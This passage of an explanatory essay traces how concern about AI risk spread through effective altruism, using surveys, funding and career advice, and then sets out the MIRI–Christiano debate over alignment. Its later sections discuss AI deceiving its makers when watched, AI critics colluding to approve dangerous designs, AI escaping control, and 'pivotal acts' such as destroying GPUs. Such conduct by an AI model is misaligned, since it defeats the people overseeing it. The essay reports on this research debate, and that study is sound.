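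80,000 Hours would keep its old articles online, though perhaps less prominently, and its job board would still list other roles if they met a higher standard. It would almost stop publishing new material on anything unrelated to AGI and researching careers in other causes. It admitted that this would leave those causes more neglected and called the change a bet that might not pay off. It pointed readers to Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, which advise on other work, and stressed that not everyone should go into AI.

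Someone who now comes to 80,000 Hours hoping to work on malaria will therefore find much more new material about AI. Commenters on the announcement asked how this would affect people who usually enter the movement through global health or animal welfare, and whether a separate brand for AI would be better. Binksmith, replying for 80,000 Hours, hoped that an open focus on AGI would make the organisation's views clearer to users. This is a fair point, since AI had already been at the top of the organisation's list for nine years.

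Others worried about how the change would affect people already in effective altruism. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. It argues that they are giving up the habit of comparing causes that led them to AI. Koehler agreed that some signs were worrying, but had also met people in AI safety who still questioned whether the field's accepted plans were best for the world.

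80,000 Hours has continued in the same direction. Its *Half-year update* (2026) reports 50 staff and a new edition of its career guide, with two added chapters on AI, to be sold in ordinary bookshops through Penguin Random House. Its choice of what to feature may also influence what kind of work newcomers imagine doing. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post from inside the field, says that the 80,000 Hours podcast favours researchers over people who start organisations.

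### Is it one community?

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied these channels from outside for *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

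Their method is qualitative. They analysed four kinds of activity, which they call sites, and asked how each one helps the community to develop and keep going:

- **Web forums and career advising** bring people in and suggest what they should do next.
- **Forecasting** produces estimates of when powerful AI will arrive.
- **Research papers** turn the concern into technical problems that people can work on, and members often share and discuss them on the same forums.
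- **Prize competitions** pay people, including outsiders, to engage with the community's questions.

The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In their spare time, the student reads safety papers posted on those forums. These channels reinforce one another. For example, forecasts of early AGI make changing careers seem urgent, and the people who change careers write more papers and forecasts.

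A 2022 prize contest offered $20,000 for persuasive arguments in favour of AI safety. In a more recent competition, the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting sought advice that a busy government official could use. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* reports that the competition received five forecasts and 29 policy submissions. Judges with experience in fields such as energy and national security graded them.

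Ahmed explained how the study began in an interview that Hendrix (2024) published as *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. She had known of the community since graduate school at Berkeley, as a tight-knit group outside the mainstream. When Bankman-Fried began to fund it heavily in 2022, she wanted to see how its ideas would reach people outside it.

A study of this kind can show that the channels fit together and that the same ideas circulate through all of them, but not how many people each channel persuaded, which surveys try to measure. Nor can it show whether those people were wrong, since climate scientists also share values and methods, recruit students and publish forecasts. The editors of the special issue had authors review one another's papers because earlier reviewers elsewhere had called some of the papers too negative or too general, which the editors regarded as pressure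 not to write about power. Whether or not the editors were right, this arrangement meant that people with a similar critical purpose did much of the checking.

The word "community" also suggests more agreement than there is. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts how they thought events would unfold and what people should do. Many gave the traditional answer, that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more of them disputed such views than the interviewer had expected. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field that has, to some extent, its own intellectual world outside academia. Researchers may share that world, along with forums, funders and vocabulary, and still disagree about basic questions.

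### Deference

Some of the 17 experts said a lack of independent thought was one of the field's mistakes. But nobody can check everything they believe, and judging the case for AI risk takes some knowledge of machine learning, economics, philosophy and forecasting. No experiment can settle it in advance. A student with an hour to spare will usually do better to ask which careful people have studied the question than to trust an opinion formed in that hour. Karnofsky's early scepticism rested partly on the same reasoning, since few AI researchers endorsed MIRI.

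Deference causes trouble when people count opinions without asking where those opinions came from. Suppose twenty people at a dinner say AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Only three of them, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have worked through the arguments, each separately. Of the other seventeen, twelve trust Ana, four trust Ben and one trusts Chloe.

Suppose also that anyone who investigates has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer, whichever answer that is. One independent "yes" is then about 2.3 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not (0.7 ÷ 0.3), and three are about 12.7 times as likely (2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33). A guest who arrived thinking there was a 10% chance of catastrophe (odds of 1 to 9) should leave with odds of 12.7 to 9, or about 59%. If the guest wrongly treats all twenty as independent, the factor is 2.33 to the twentieth power, or about 23 million, and the guest leaves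 feeling certain.

Now suppose Ana finds a mistake in her reasoning and changes her mind. Her twelve followers change theirs too, so the table goes from unanimous to split thirteen to seven, but only one investigation has come out differently. Ana's "no" and Ben's "yes" cancel out, which leaves Chloe's "yes", so the guest's estimate should fall to about 21%. Ana's change of mind is evidence, but her followers' agreement adds very little to it.

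The followers' opinions would carry some weight if they had chosen carefully whom to trust, for example by checking how Ana's earlier judgements had turned out. But the three investigators may be less independent than they look. If Ben and Chloe both began with an essay by Ana, they may have repeated her mistake.

Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Bostrom talked with members of MIRI on mailing lists for more than a decade before he published *Superintelligence*, and that the book drew largely on ideas from MIRI and his own institute. A reader who finds both Bostrom and Yudkowsky convincing has therefore heard from two people who had long been shaping each other's views. Karnofsky was in the same position when he came to rely on Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

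Even inside the movement, members defer to their leaders only up to a point. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told Taillandier and her colleagues that the leaders' growing interest in existential risk had caused tension and might feel "out of touch" to the rest of the community.

### Did donors build the field?

Some critics think money explains the spread better than argument or trust. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society and an editor of the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that wealthy believers had created a "funnel" that pulls scientists and policy people into one ideology. He said effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked what other ideas this crowds out. Ahmed described computer science professors who accepted money from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund to free themselves from teaching. She said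 they saw it as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. She had also seen people on forums suggest leaving out or playing down a project's connection to effective altruism, which makes the influence of such money harder to trace.

The dates don't fit the claim that donors created the concern. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the danger more than a decade before Open Philanthropy made AI a focus area in 2016. MIRI did need donors from the start. Campos and Schiff mention a small group of private supporters and name the investor Peter Thiel as its lead donor. But MIRI's first donations came when it still hoped to hasten superintelligence.

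The main argument of Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres concerns ideas, although they are often associated with the charge about money. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the drive to build AGI to the eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, and argue that its supporters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, told Hendrix that the profit motive was at most half of the explanation for the leading AI companies. On this account, the believers came before the investors. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. Even if the label is informative, it supports the view that the concern is older than the large grants.

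Money had much more to do with the field's size. Taillandier and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research between 2016 and 2023. It also openly funded recruitment. Rose wrote that the 2020 survey was meant to help make better grants to support people in longtermist work and "increase their number". This largely confirms Metcalf's description of a funnel, though it does not show that anyone had to pretend to agree.

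The survey suggests that many respondents encountered ideas about AI risk before large grants reached the field, and were deciding what to do about them as paid work became available. The median respondent first encountered these ideas in 2015, so roughly half had done so before Open Philanthropy made AI a focus area. Rose thought most of the influences that respondents described fell between 2015 and 2018, when the large grants were beginning.

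It is harder to tell what led 80,000 Hours to put AI at the top of its list in 2016, the same year that its future largest funder chose AI as a focus area. Both organisations had close ties to the same circle in Oxford and San Francisco, and either could have reached that conclusion without the other. The funder did not need to persuade people who already agreed with it, but its money let them reach far more newcomers than a group with the opposite opinion could.

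## How far has it spread, and by persuasion or selection?

In 2024, about 70% of respondents to effective altruism's main survey, now run by Rethink Priorities, rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, up from fewer than half in 2017. The survey is good evidence that concern about AI has spread but weaker evidence of why, because average opinion can shift both when members change their minds and when people join or leave.

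### What the survey measures

Respondents see a list of causes and choose one of five answers for each, from "no resources" to "top priority". Researchers often score these answers from 1 to 5 and average them. The question is about what effective altruists should prioritise, so a high rating for AI does not imply a high estimate of the danger. Someone might rate AI a top priority because even a 2% chance of extinction seems intolerable, or because so few people work on AI risk.

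The question's wording has hardly changed since 2015, but the list of causes has. In 2015 and 2017 it had one entry for AI and one for everything else about the far future. In 2018 the researchers listed biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks separately, which spread longtermist votes over more options. They asked for a single top priority but let people mark several, and about one in six marked more than one in both 2018 and 2019.

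In 2019 Rethink Priorities also made respondents choose one of five broad causes, and 40.8% chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks. Not all of them were worried about AI. Of the people who had called climate change a top priority, 46% picked this category.

Nobody has a list of all effective altruists to sample at random, so researchers advertise the survey wherever they expect to find them. The volunteer group .impact warned in *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* that respondents were unlikely to be representative.

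### How support for AI grew

The ranges in this table cover several causes, including AI.

| Survey | AI's place among "top priority" answers | Rated AI top or near-top |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | third at best, with no more than 9.4% | – |
| 2017 | third, with 16% | about 45% |
| 2018 | second | 31–48% |
| 2019 | third | 44–49% |
| 2024 | first, with 35% | about 70% |

Opposition to AI as a cause shrank early. McCormick (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, reported that the share of respondents who would give it no resources had fallen from about 16% to about 6% in two years. Global poverty was still far ahead in 2017, when 41% called it the top priority. The share rating AI a top or near-top priority then barely changed until 2019, so most of the growth in that share came later.

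Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the 2024 results, from about 1,850 people. Average ratings of most causes peaked around 2020. By 2024 climate change, mental health, nuclear security and research on cause prioritization had fallen to their lowest ratings so far. Only AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily since they were added to the list. AI risk now averages just under 4 out of 5, about the same as global health and poverty, which 30% of respondents called the top priority.

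Even after AI's rise, the average respondent would give most of the movement's resources to other causes. On average, respondents would give 36.6% to helping people in the near term, 35.0% to longtermist causes (the category that includes AI) and 24.3% to helping animals in the near term.

### Which members worry most

Ballan calls engagement by far the strongest predictor of a member's priorities. Respondents rate their own engagement on a five-step scale. Someone with "mild" engagement may have read a few articles, while a "highly" engaged person may help to lead a group or work for an effective altruist organisation. Researchers usually combine the top two steps and compare them with the other three.

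In the 2022 survey, 47% of the more engaged half of respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, and 13% gave it only to causes that help people in the near term. Among the less engaged, these figures were 26% and 31%. Two years later, the more engaged wanted 38.9% of resources to go to longtermist causes and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term, while the less engaged wanted 29.7% and 45.8%. The more engaged also rated animal welfare higher, so engagement is not linked only to enthusiasm for AI.

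Priorities also differ by how people entered the movement. In the 2019 data, the odds of calling AI the top priority were 2.5 times as high for LessWrong members as for other respondents with similar characteristics (plausible range 1.8 to 3.4). For people who came through 80,000 Hours, the odds of giving AI a higher rating were 1.9 times as high. Those who came through Giving What We Can were 10 percentage points more likely to choose global poverty as their one broad cause, and those who came through Peter Singer's charity The Life You Can Save were 16 points more likely. Some of the division over causes therefore probably begins before people join the movement.

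In the earlier surveys, ratings of AI differed widely by place and gender. McCormick found that 62.7% of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area rated AI as a top or near-top priority in 2017, compared with 44.6% elsewhere. According to the *EA Survey 2018 Series*, 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women called AI the top priority, while 7.9% of men and 15.7% of women chose climate change. In 2024, demographic differences mattered much less than engagement, and being a student made little difference. People who wanted the movement to defer to mainstream experts rated AI lower.

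In 2019, membership, route into the movement, diet, gender and the other factors together explained no more than about 15% of the variation in people's choices. Why some members worry about AI and others don't is still mostly unexplained.

### Three explanations

More involved members may worry about AI because they have heard more of the arguments and found them convincing. It may also be that people who already worry about AI get more involved because the movement offers them jobs and company. Or people who remain unconvinced may leave, so that those who stay are mostly the ones who worry.

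A reader of the 2018 survey results asked whether the spread was due to persuasion or selection. David Moss, one of the survey's researchers, replied that several mechanisms were probably involved and might reinforce one another. He had seen people change their views after hearing the movement's arguments, mostly in favour of longtermist causes. But he also thought that supporters of causes with less official backing might leave in larger numbers, especially when others implied that they had not really understood effective altruism. He knew many people who talked of leaving for this reason, but none who had left.

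### A made-up example: more agreement without persuasion

Suppose a movement has 1,000 members, 300 of whom consider AI risk the top priority. Each year, 5% of that group and 20% of the other members leave. Nobody joins or changes their mind.

| | Put AI first | Put another cause first | Share putting AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| After 1 year | 285 | 560 | 34% |
| After 3 years | 257 | 358 | 42% |
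| After 5 years | 232 | 229 | 50% |

In this movement, support for work on AI risk rises from 30% to 50% over five years because other members leave, without anyone changing their mind. Someone who surveyed it only at the start and end might wrongly conclude that the arguments had persuaded people. The departures can also make later persuasion easier, because a newcomer who judges the question by counting opinions would find half the members worried about AI.

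The result depends heavily on the gap between the two rates. If the other members left at 10% a year instead of 20%, AI's share would reach only 36%.

In the example, the number of AI supporters falls from 300 to 232. In the real surveys, the number of people who called AI the top priority rose from 237 in 2017 to about 650 in 2024, while the number who chose global poverty fell from 601 to about 555. These counts are rough because the surveys reach an unknown and changing part of the movement. But if the growth is real, departures alone cannot explain it, and the movement must have converted members, recruited people who were already worried, or both.

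Departures may still have added to the effect. About 3,000 people rated the causes in 2022, but only about 1,850 did in 2024. Some may have stopped responding because they left effective altruism, though others may have been tired of surveys.

### Evidence that people changed their minds

The most direct evidence comes from a group of people surveyed twice. *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) used scrambled email addresses to match 184 people who answered surveys in both 2015 and 2017. Over those two years, 36 of them (19.6%) raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 (3.8%) lowered it from that level. Global poverty lost 17 people and gained 9. Because the same people answered both times, people joining or leaving effective altruism can't explain this shift towards AI.

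The 2019 survey asked a larger group whether they had prioritised a different cause when they first got involved. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% had. Among those who had changed, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 11% from climate change, and 54% now favoured the long-term future. More than half of the people who favoured the long-term future had changed cause, compared with 16% of those who favoured global poverty. People who had left global poverty or animal welfare had moved to AI more often than to any other cause, although most had moved to something else.

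Nobody changes cause in the made-up example, so answers like these show that selection is not the whole explanation. But they are an imperfect measure of persuasion. Most people began with global poverty, so many of the converts were bound to come from there. The answers also depend on people's memories of what they once believed. And people who joined because of global poverty, never changed their minds and left before 2019 are missing from that year's answers.

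It is also unclear what persuaded people. A member who came to fear AI between 2015 and 2017 might have read Bostrom, deferred to friends or followed the news about machine learning. Hurford and Barnett thought longer exposure to effective altruism made people more willing to support work on AI. Part of their evidence was that members who had learned of the movement by 2013 rated AI higher than later arrivals did. This comparison is risky because people who arrive in different years may differ from the start. In Hurford and Barnett's own figures, newcomers supported work on poverty less than veterans did in 2015, but more than veterans did in 2017.

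The 2019 data also show that more engaged members were more likely to have changed cause, with odds about 1.9 times as high. There would be no reason to expect this if worried people had become more involved without changing their views. But the change of cause may have come before the engagement. A member might be convinced about AI first and then take a job at an effective altruist organisation, which moves them to the top of the engagement scale.

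### Evidence that the unconvinced leave

Members who favour longtermist causes tend to be more satisfied with the movement and more likely to expect to stay in it. The *EA Survey 2022* found a correlation of 0.25 with satisfaction and 0.29 with expecting to stay. The link remained after the researchers controlled for engagement, age and gender, but it is modest. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in people's expectations of staying.

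Only 5.1% of respondents thought they would probably not be involved in three years, and 84.1% thought they would. In the made-up example, nearly half of those who don't put AI first leave within three years. Real leaving rates are surely higher than people predict, and the survey misses those who have already left. But nothing in these answers suggests a gap in annual leaving rates as wide as the example's 5% against 20%.

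Among people whose interest in effective altruism had declined in the year before the 2019 survey, 12% gave a mismatch between their preferred causes and the movement's as a reason. The only more common reason was being too busy, at 18%.

After the FTX collapse, many members pulled back. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* reports a smaller survey of 398 people, conducted about a year later, in which 39% were less engaged than the year before and 29% were more engaged. Almost a third had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, but only 5.5% had stopped going to events and 2.5% had stopped donating.

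Respondents could also explain any dissatisfaction, and 304 did. The way the movement prioritises causes was a very important reason for 22%, its leadership for 20%, and problems of diversity and fairness for 19%. Too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism was a very important reason for 16%, though this complaint overlaps heavily with the one about causes. FTX itself was one for 13%. Complaints about AI and the choice of causes were therefore at least as common as complaints about the FTX scandal, but this does not show that they drove people out. Rethink Priorities found no obvious link between any particular complaint and especially low satisfaction.

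The survey went mainly to people who had answered before and agreed to further contact, plus readers of the EA Forum, so it was unlikely to reach people who had left the community. One commenter noticed that satisfaction had fallen because more people gave scores of 3 to 5 out of 10, while almost nobody gave a 1, and suspected that the unhappiest members had stopped answering. Moss thought the sample was too small to support that inference, and said there was no feasible way to correct for the absence of people who had left in a survey of this kind.

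To tell the three explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people from the time they joined, ask them every year how they rate each cause and how involved they are, and keep contacting them after they left. If involvement persuades people, their ratings of AI should rise after they get more involved. If people who are already worried get more involved, their ratings should be high beforehand. If the unconvinced leave, those who left should have rated AI lower in their last answers before leaving than those who stayed.

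Discussing the 2018 results, Moss said the team could not tell how much people were changing their views because it had no individual-level data on this. The closest available data cover the 184 people matched by Hurford and Barnett. But the survey did not ask about engagement until 2019, so their answers don't show whether concern or involvement came first, and the group includes only people who were still answering after two years. The evidence shows that many members changed their minds and that departures probably helped, but not how much each contributed.

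### Has AI crowded out other causes?

Members who favour global health or animals often describe the change as imposed on the movement rather than won by argument. One commenter on the survey results pointed out that the organisations that recruit and support members get most of their money from Open Philanthropy, and that most of that money goes to longtermist projects. On this view, a cause with so much funding will naturally have many supporters, and the surprising result is how popular global health has remained. Others mention a job board full of AI positions, or say they know people who lost interest because the movement had replaced concrete help with speculation.

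Some also object to the measure of engagement. Working for an effective altruist organisation puts someone at the top of the scale, while a doctor who gives a fifth of her salary to malaria charities but rarely talks to other effective altruists may rank much lower, though she could be just as committed. Since much of the work on global health happens outside the movement, the scale may make supporters of that cause look less committed than they are. Moss accepted that engagement is not the same as commitment, but replied that other signs of involvement show the same pattern, and that even people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge were more inclined towards longtermist causes than those who had not.

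The main defence of the shift is that priorities should change with the evidence. If dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, it would be strange to keep the 2015 ranking. 80,000 Hours gave much the same reason when it turned to AI in 2025. The surveys offer this defence some support. Between 2022 and 2024, agreement with longtermism fell very slightly while AI's rating kept rising, so growing concern for the far future is unlikely to explain the recent rise. Faster progress in AI is a more natural explanation, but it is hard to test because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed. Members got a new reason to worry about AI just as they got a new reason to leave, and surveys two years apart cannot separate the effects.

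Even if the new ranking of causes is right, it may affect who joins. In a supplementary survey around the start of 2024, 31.5% of respondents thought they probably would not have got involved if the movement had paid little attention to the causes they cared about at the time. Many people who now work on AI joined because of global poverty, so a movement that newcomers know only for AI could lose future AI researchers as well as future donors to malaria charities. It would also have fewer members with a reason to look hard for mistakes in the case for prioritising AI.

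## What do MIRI and other safety researchers disagree about?

MIRI wanted a mathematical theory of sound reasoning before anyone built a very capable machine. Paul Christiano, like most safety researchers at the AI companies, preferred to study existing neural networks and improve the methods as the networks grew. The two sides disagree mainly about what the last years before AI can overpower humanity will look like, and how much researchers can learn during them.

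### Why MIRI put theory first

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain MIRI's programme. In one experiment they cite, a program had to evolve a circuit that produced an oscillating signal. The program used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this trick in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant.

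A far more capable machine could find much stranger shortcuts, and one of them might be catastrophic. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that even extensive testing was not enough, and that the makers should also understand exactly what problem the machine is meant to solve and why it can be expected to solve it. Explaining why had to wait until someone had a design for such a machine, but mathematicians could start on defining the problem.

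MIRI compared the study of general intelligence to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution: list every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards. No computer can do this for a whole game, but programmers know from the description what a practical chess program approximates. MIRI wanted a similar description of general intelligence.

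Soares and Fallenstein accepted that AI systems might eventually do much of the remaining research. But they chose problems that they thought people could not safely hand over to those systems. One was how to build a machine that has no incentive to deceive its makers, since a machine with that incentive would be hard to trust with the work.

### A market in unproved statements

One problem MIRI worked on was how confident to be in a mathematical claim that nobody has proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory helps little, because it requires anyone who is certain of some axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them, which real reasoners don't have time to work out. A programmer might reasonably give a 10% chance that a long calculation will end in a 7, even though the answer is already fixed. A machine that plans ahead has to make many such guesses, including about what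 it will conclude later.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time, and explained it as a stock market. In a shorter paper's description, each statement has shares that are worth $1 each if the statement is true and nothing if it is false (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*). If the reasoner thinks a statement is 50% likely, anyone may buy or sell its shares at 50 cents.

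The prices must meet the logical induction criterion. Roughly, this means that no trader who calculates reasonably fast and can lose only a limited amount can earn unlimited profits. Suppose a slow program prints one digit a day, a tenth of the digits are 7s, and no quick method can predict which. If the reasoner keeps pricing "tomorrow's digit is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader can sell a share every day. The trader collects 30 cents each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents a day. The criterion doesn't allow this profit to grow forever, so the reasoner has to move its price towards 10 cents, which matches the true odds, even though it can't calculate the digits in advance.

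Other useful properties follow from the same condition. If one statement implies another, the reasoner ends up giving the first a probability no higher than the second's. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, as a sensible person who expects to learn more would.

This was real progress on a problem that standard probability theory leaves open. But many of the guarantees concern the long run, so the probabilities the algorithm assigns today may still be badly wrong, and it is much too slow to use. It also doesn't address what goals a machine should have. MIRI valued the work for the kind of understanding that Shannon had given chess programmers. Whether that would help with AI depended on whether future systems would resemble the idealized algorithm. Open Philanthropy, which had outside experts review MIRI's papers, had strong reservations about the research.

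### The machine-learning answer

Christiano thought researchers could turn most of MIRI's problems into learning problems. They would train a network to do what people want, look for where the training fails, and improve the training. But training needs a way to score the network's work, and people cannot reliably score the work of a system that understands more than they do.

Christiano proposed using AI to help with the scoring. Suppose one AI designs a bridge too complicated for an engineer to assess. Another AI, trained to find faults, objects that a particular joint will crack in cold weather. The engineer can check that joint without understanding the whole design. The critic improves as the designer does. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that he was most optimistic about training in which the scoring "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being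 trained".

This works only if checking an idea is much easier than having it. Christiano says it is, in almost every area of research and development. Yudkowsky had already argued against this in *AGI Ruin* (2022), the list of dangers that Christiano was answering. He thinks any plan powerful enough to protect the world from other AIs would rely on facts people don't know. Similarly, someone from the thirteenth century could study the correct design of an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold.

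Yudkowsky also expects very capable AIs to make deals with one another, so an AI critic might approve a dangerous design in exchange for a share of the gains. Christiano answers that the method does not depend on the critic's loyalty, because developers can keep training until they find an AI that raises convincing objections. He thinks Yudkowsky switches between claiming that AIs will collude and claiming that training cannot select for useful criticism, when the argument needs both claims.

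The two had argued about much of this in late 2021, when MIRI hosted online chats with researchers from other groups and published the transcripts almost unedited. In one chat, Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, suggested that AI might speed up alignment research before it was able to take over. Yudkowsky thought this was among the most dangerous jobs to give an AI, because one that could write AI code and understand human psychology in detail would already have much of what it needed to escape control.

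One reason for Ngo's optimism, given in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), was that AI had met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. He asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without becoming dangerous. Yudkowsky allowed that one might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining a huge number of memorised patterns, but he doubted that alignment research was much like proving a theorem. Success in mathematics alone therefore cannot settle their disagreement, because both considered it possible.

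### Sudden or gradual?

Yudkowsky had been debating the speed of AI progress since 2008, when he argued with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural or industrial revolutions. Christiano also expects gradual change, but much faster. He thinks that once AI has a large impact, the world will probably become unrecognisable within years, and possibly within months.

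Christiano proposed calling the change "gradual" if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI abruptly killed everyone.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. If the better one could transform the world, the slightly worse one should already be very valuable, and developers will use it. Yudkowsky grants that there will be earlier versions but denies that their effects must be nearly as large. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces on average slightly less than one other, and grows exponentially if it produces slightly more. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons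 become about 45 if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, and about 22 billion if it is 1.001 times the size. He thinks AI that improves AI may cross a similar threshold.

Yudkowsky's other main example is the difference between chimpanzees and people. Their brains are similar, but only people build spacecraft. Christiano thinks this is a poor guide, because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at engineering, whereas AI developers try to make every version useful. Yudkowsky replies that what evolution selected for doesn't matter, because the example shows that a modest change to a brain can open up many abilities at once, and AI developers might stumble on a similar change. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) likewise argues that AI able to do science will probably outperform people immediately or very soon.

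Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a testable prediction on which they clearly disagreed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true.

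Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability Christiano had. If the bet were a fair test of their whole outlooks, someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky two to one. Christiano had said that losing might raise his own probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and was weak evidence about progress in areas where companies were already investing heavily.

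Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) also notes that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any of those, so the result looks like less of a leap than the medal suggests. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had used only general-purpose techniques. Yudkowsky can cite this as evidence that abilities spread easily from one area to another, and Christiano can cite it as evidence that familiar methods keep improving without a special breakthrough. The result counts in Yudkowsky's favour as a forecaster, but it is weak evidence about whether the final steps to superintelligence will be sudden.

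### Will the methods carry over?

Yudkowsky thinks that if researchers avoided much of the danger by building only weak systems, someone else would build a strong one. He thinks the first developers of very capable AI would therefore have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used for training AI. He says he does not advocate this and uses it only to indicate how much power is needed. An AI that powerful could also kill everyone, so its developers would have to train it safely while it was less capable and then rely on that training once it was more capable.

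*AGI Ruin* compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for a long time human behaviour served that end. Then people became capable enough to invent contraception. Their abilities still worked in an entirely new environment, but their behaviour was no longer "aligned" with what natural selection had favoured. Yudkowsky expects the same of AI, because observations correct an AI's bad predictions, but nothing corrects a bad goal that produces good behaviour during training.

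Christiano accepts more of this than his long list of disagreements suggests. He agrees that an AI will learn how the world works more reliably than it will learn to be nice, and that beyond some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all behave well in training because they would lose influence if they didn't. But he denies that developers will train a weak system and then trust it after one enormous jump in capability, because they can continue training as the system gradually becomes more capable.

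He prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He thinks that if people had bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, humans would probably have both traits across the present range of human ability. If the friendliest and most intelligent people kept running the process carefully, it might not break down until ability was far beyond that range. Yudkowsky doubts that safeguards would keep working as ability grows, because he expects a rapid gain in ability to undermine many of them at about the same time.

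Neither analogy is strong evidence. Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, but no one was inspecting the results or adjusting what was selected for, as AI developers can. Breeders can do both, but none has worked with an animal more intelligent than humans.

The behaviour of current models is also hard to use as evidence for either side. When a model is helpful and follows instructions in situations its developers did not train it for, Christiano's side can count this as a sign that training generalises at least a little. But under Yudkowsky's argument, a system that cannot yet overpower anyone would behave in much the same way. Bad behaviour in current models is more informative about particular methods, but it can also be read in two ways, since it shows that the methods fail and lets researchers study the failure while it is still harmless.

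### Learning from failure

Engineers usually learn by building things that break. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger from AI comes from being unable to learn this way, because the first serious mistake with a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. He does not claim that alignment is impossible, and thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He also says he would accept an AI that did the necessary work with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

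Christiano agrees that people must succeed on the first "critical" try, but he accuses Yudkowsky of confusing this with the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything useful beforehand. Researchers can create small-scale versions of alignment failures, test whether they can explain what is happening inside a network, and compare methods. But he thinks nothing forces companies to wait for the answers, because they can sell valuable products without solving alignment. In his view, this makes alignment vastly harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically.

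They apply this to deception, such as an AI behaving well only because it knows its makers are watching. Yudkowsky writes that researchers can try to produce such problems early, but must predict which ones will appear, produce them in a realistic form, and find solutions that still work on a much more capable system. He expects about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence to appear only after this kind of deception does.

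Christiano sees no reason why researchers couldn't study deception in advance. Later problems matter only if researchers solve deception, because otherwise everyone is already dead, and once they have solved it they can go on to study the rest. He therefore thinks these hidden problems add less to the overall danger than Yudkowsky's argument implies. His reasoning is convincing only if a solution to deception stays reliable long enough for researchers to find the other problems, so it again depends on whether methods carry over.

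### How likely did researchers think catastrophe was?

Christiano's estimates were much lower than Yudkowsky's but still alarming. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the risk at about 10% and said that many people who cared about AI risk would put it higher.

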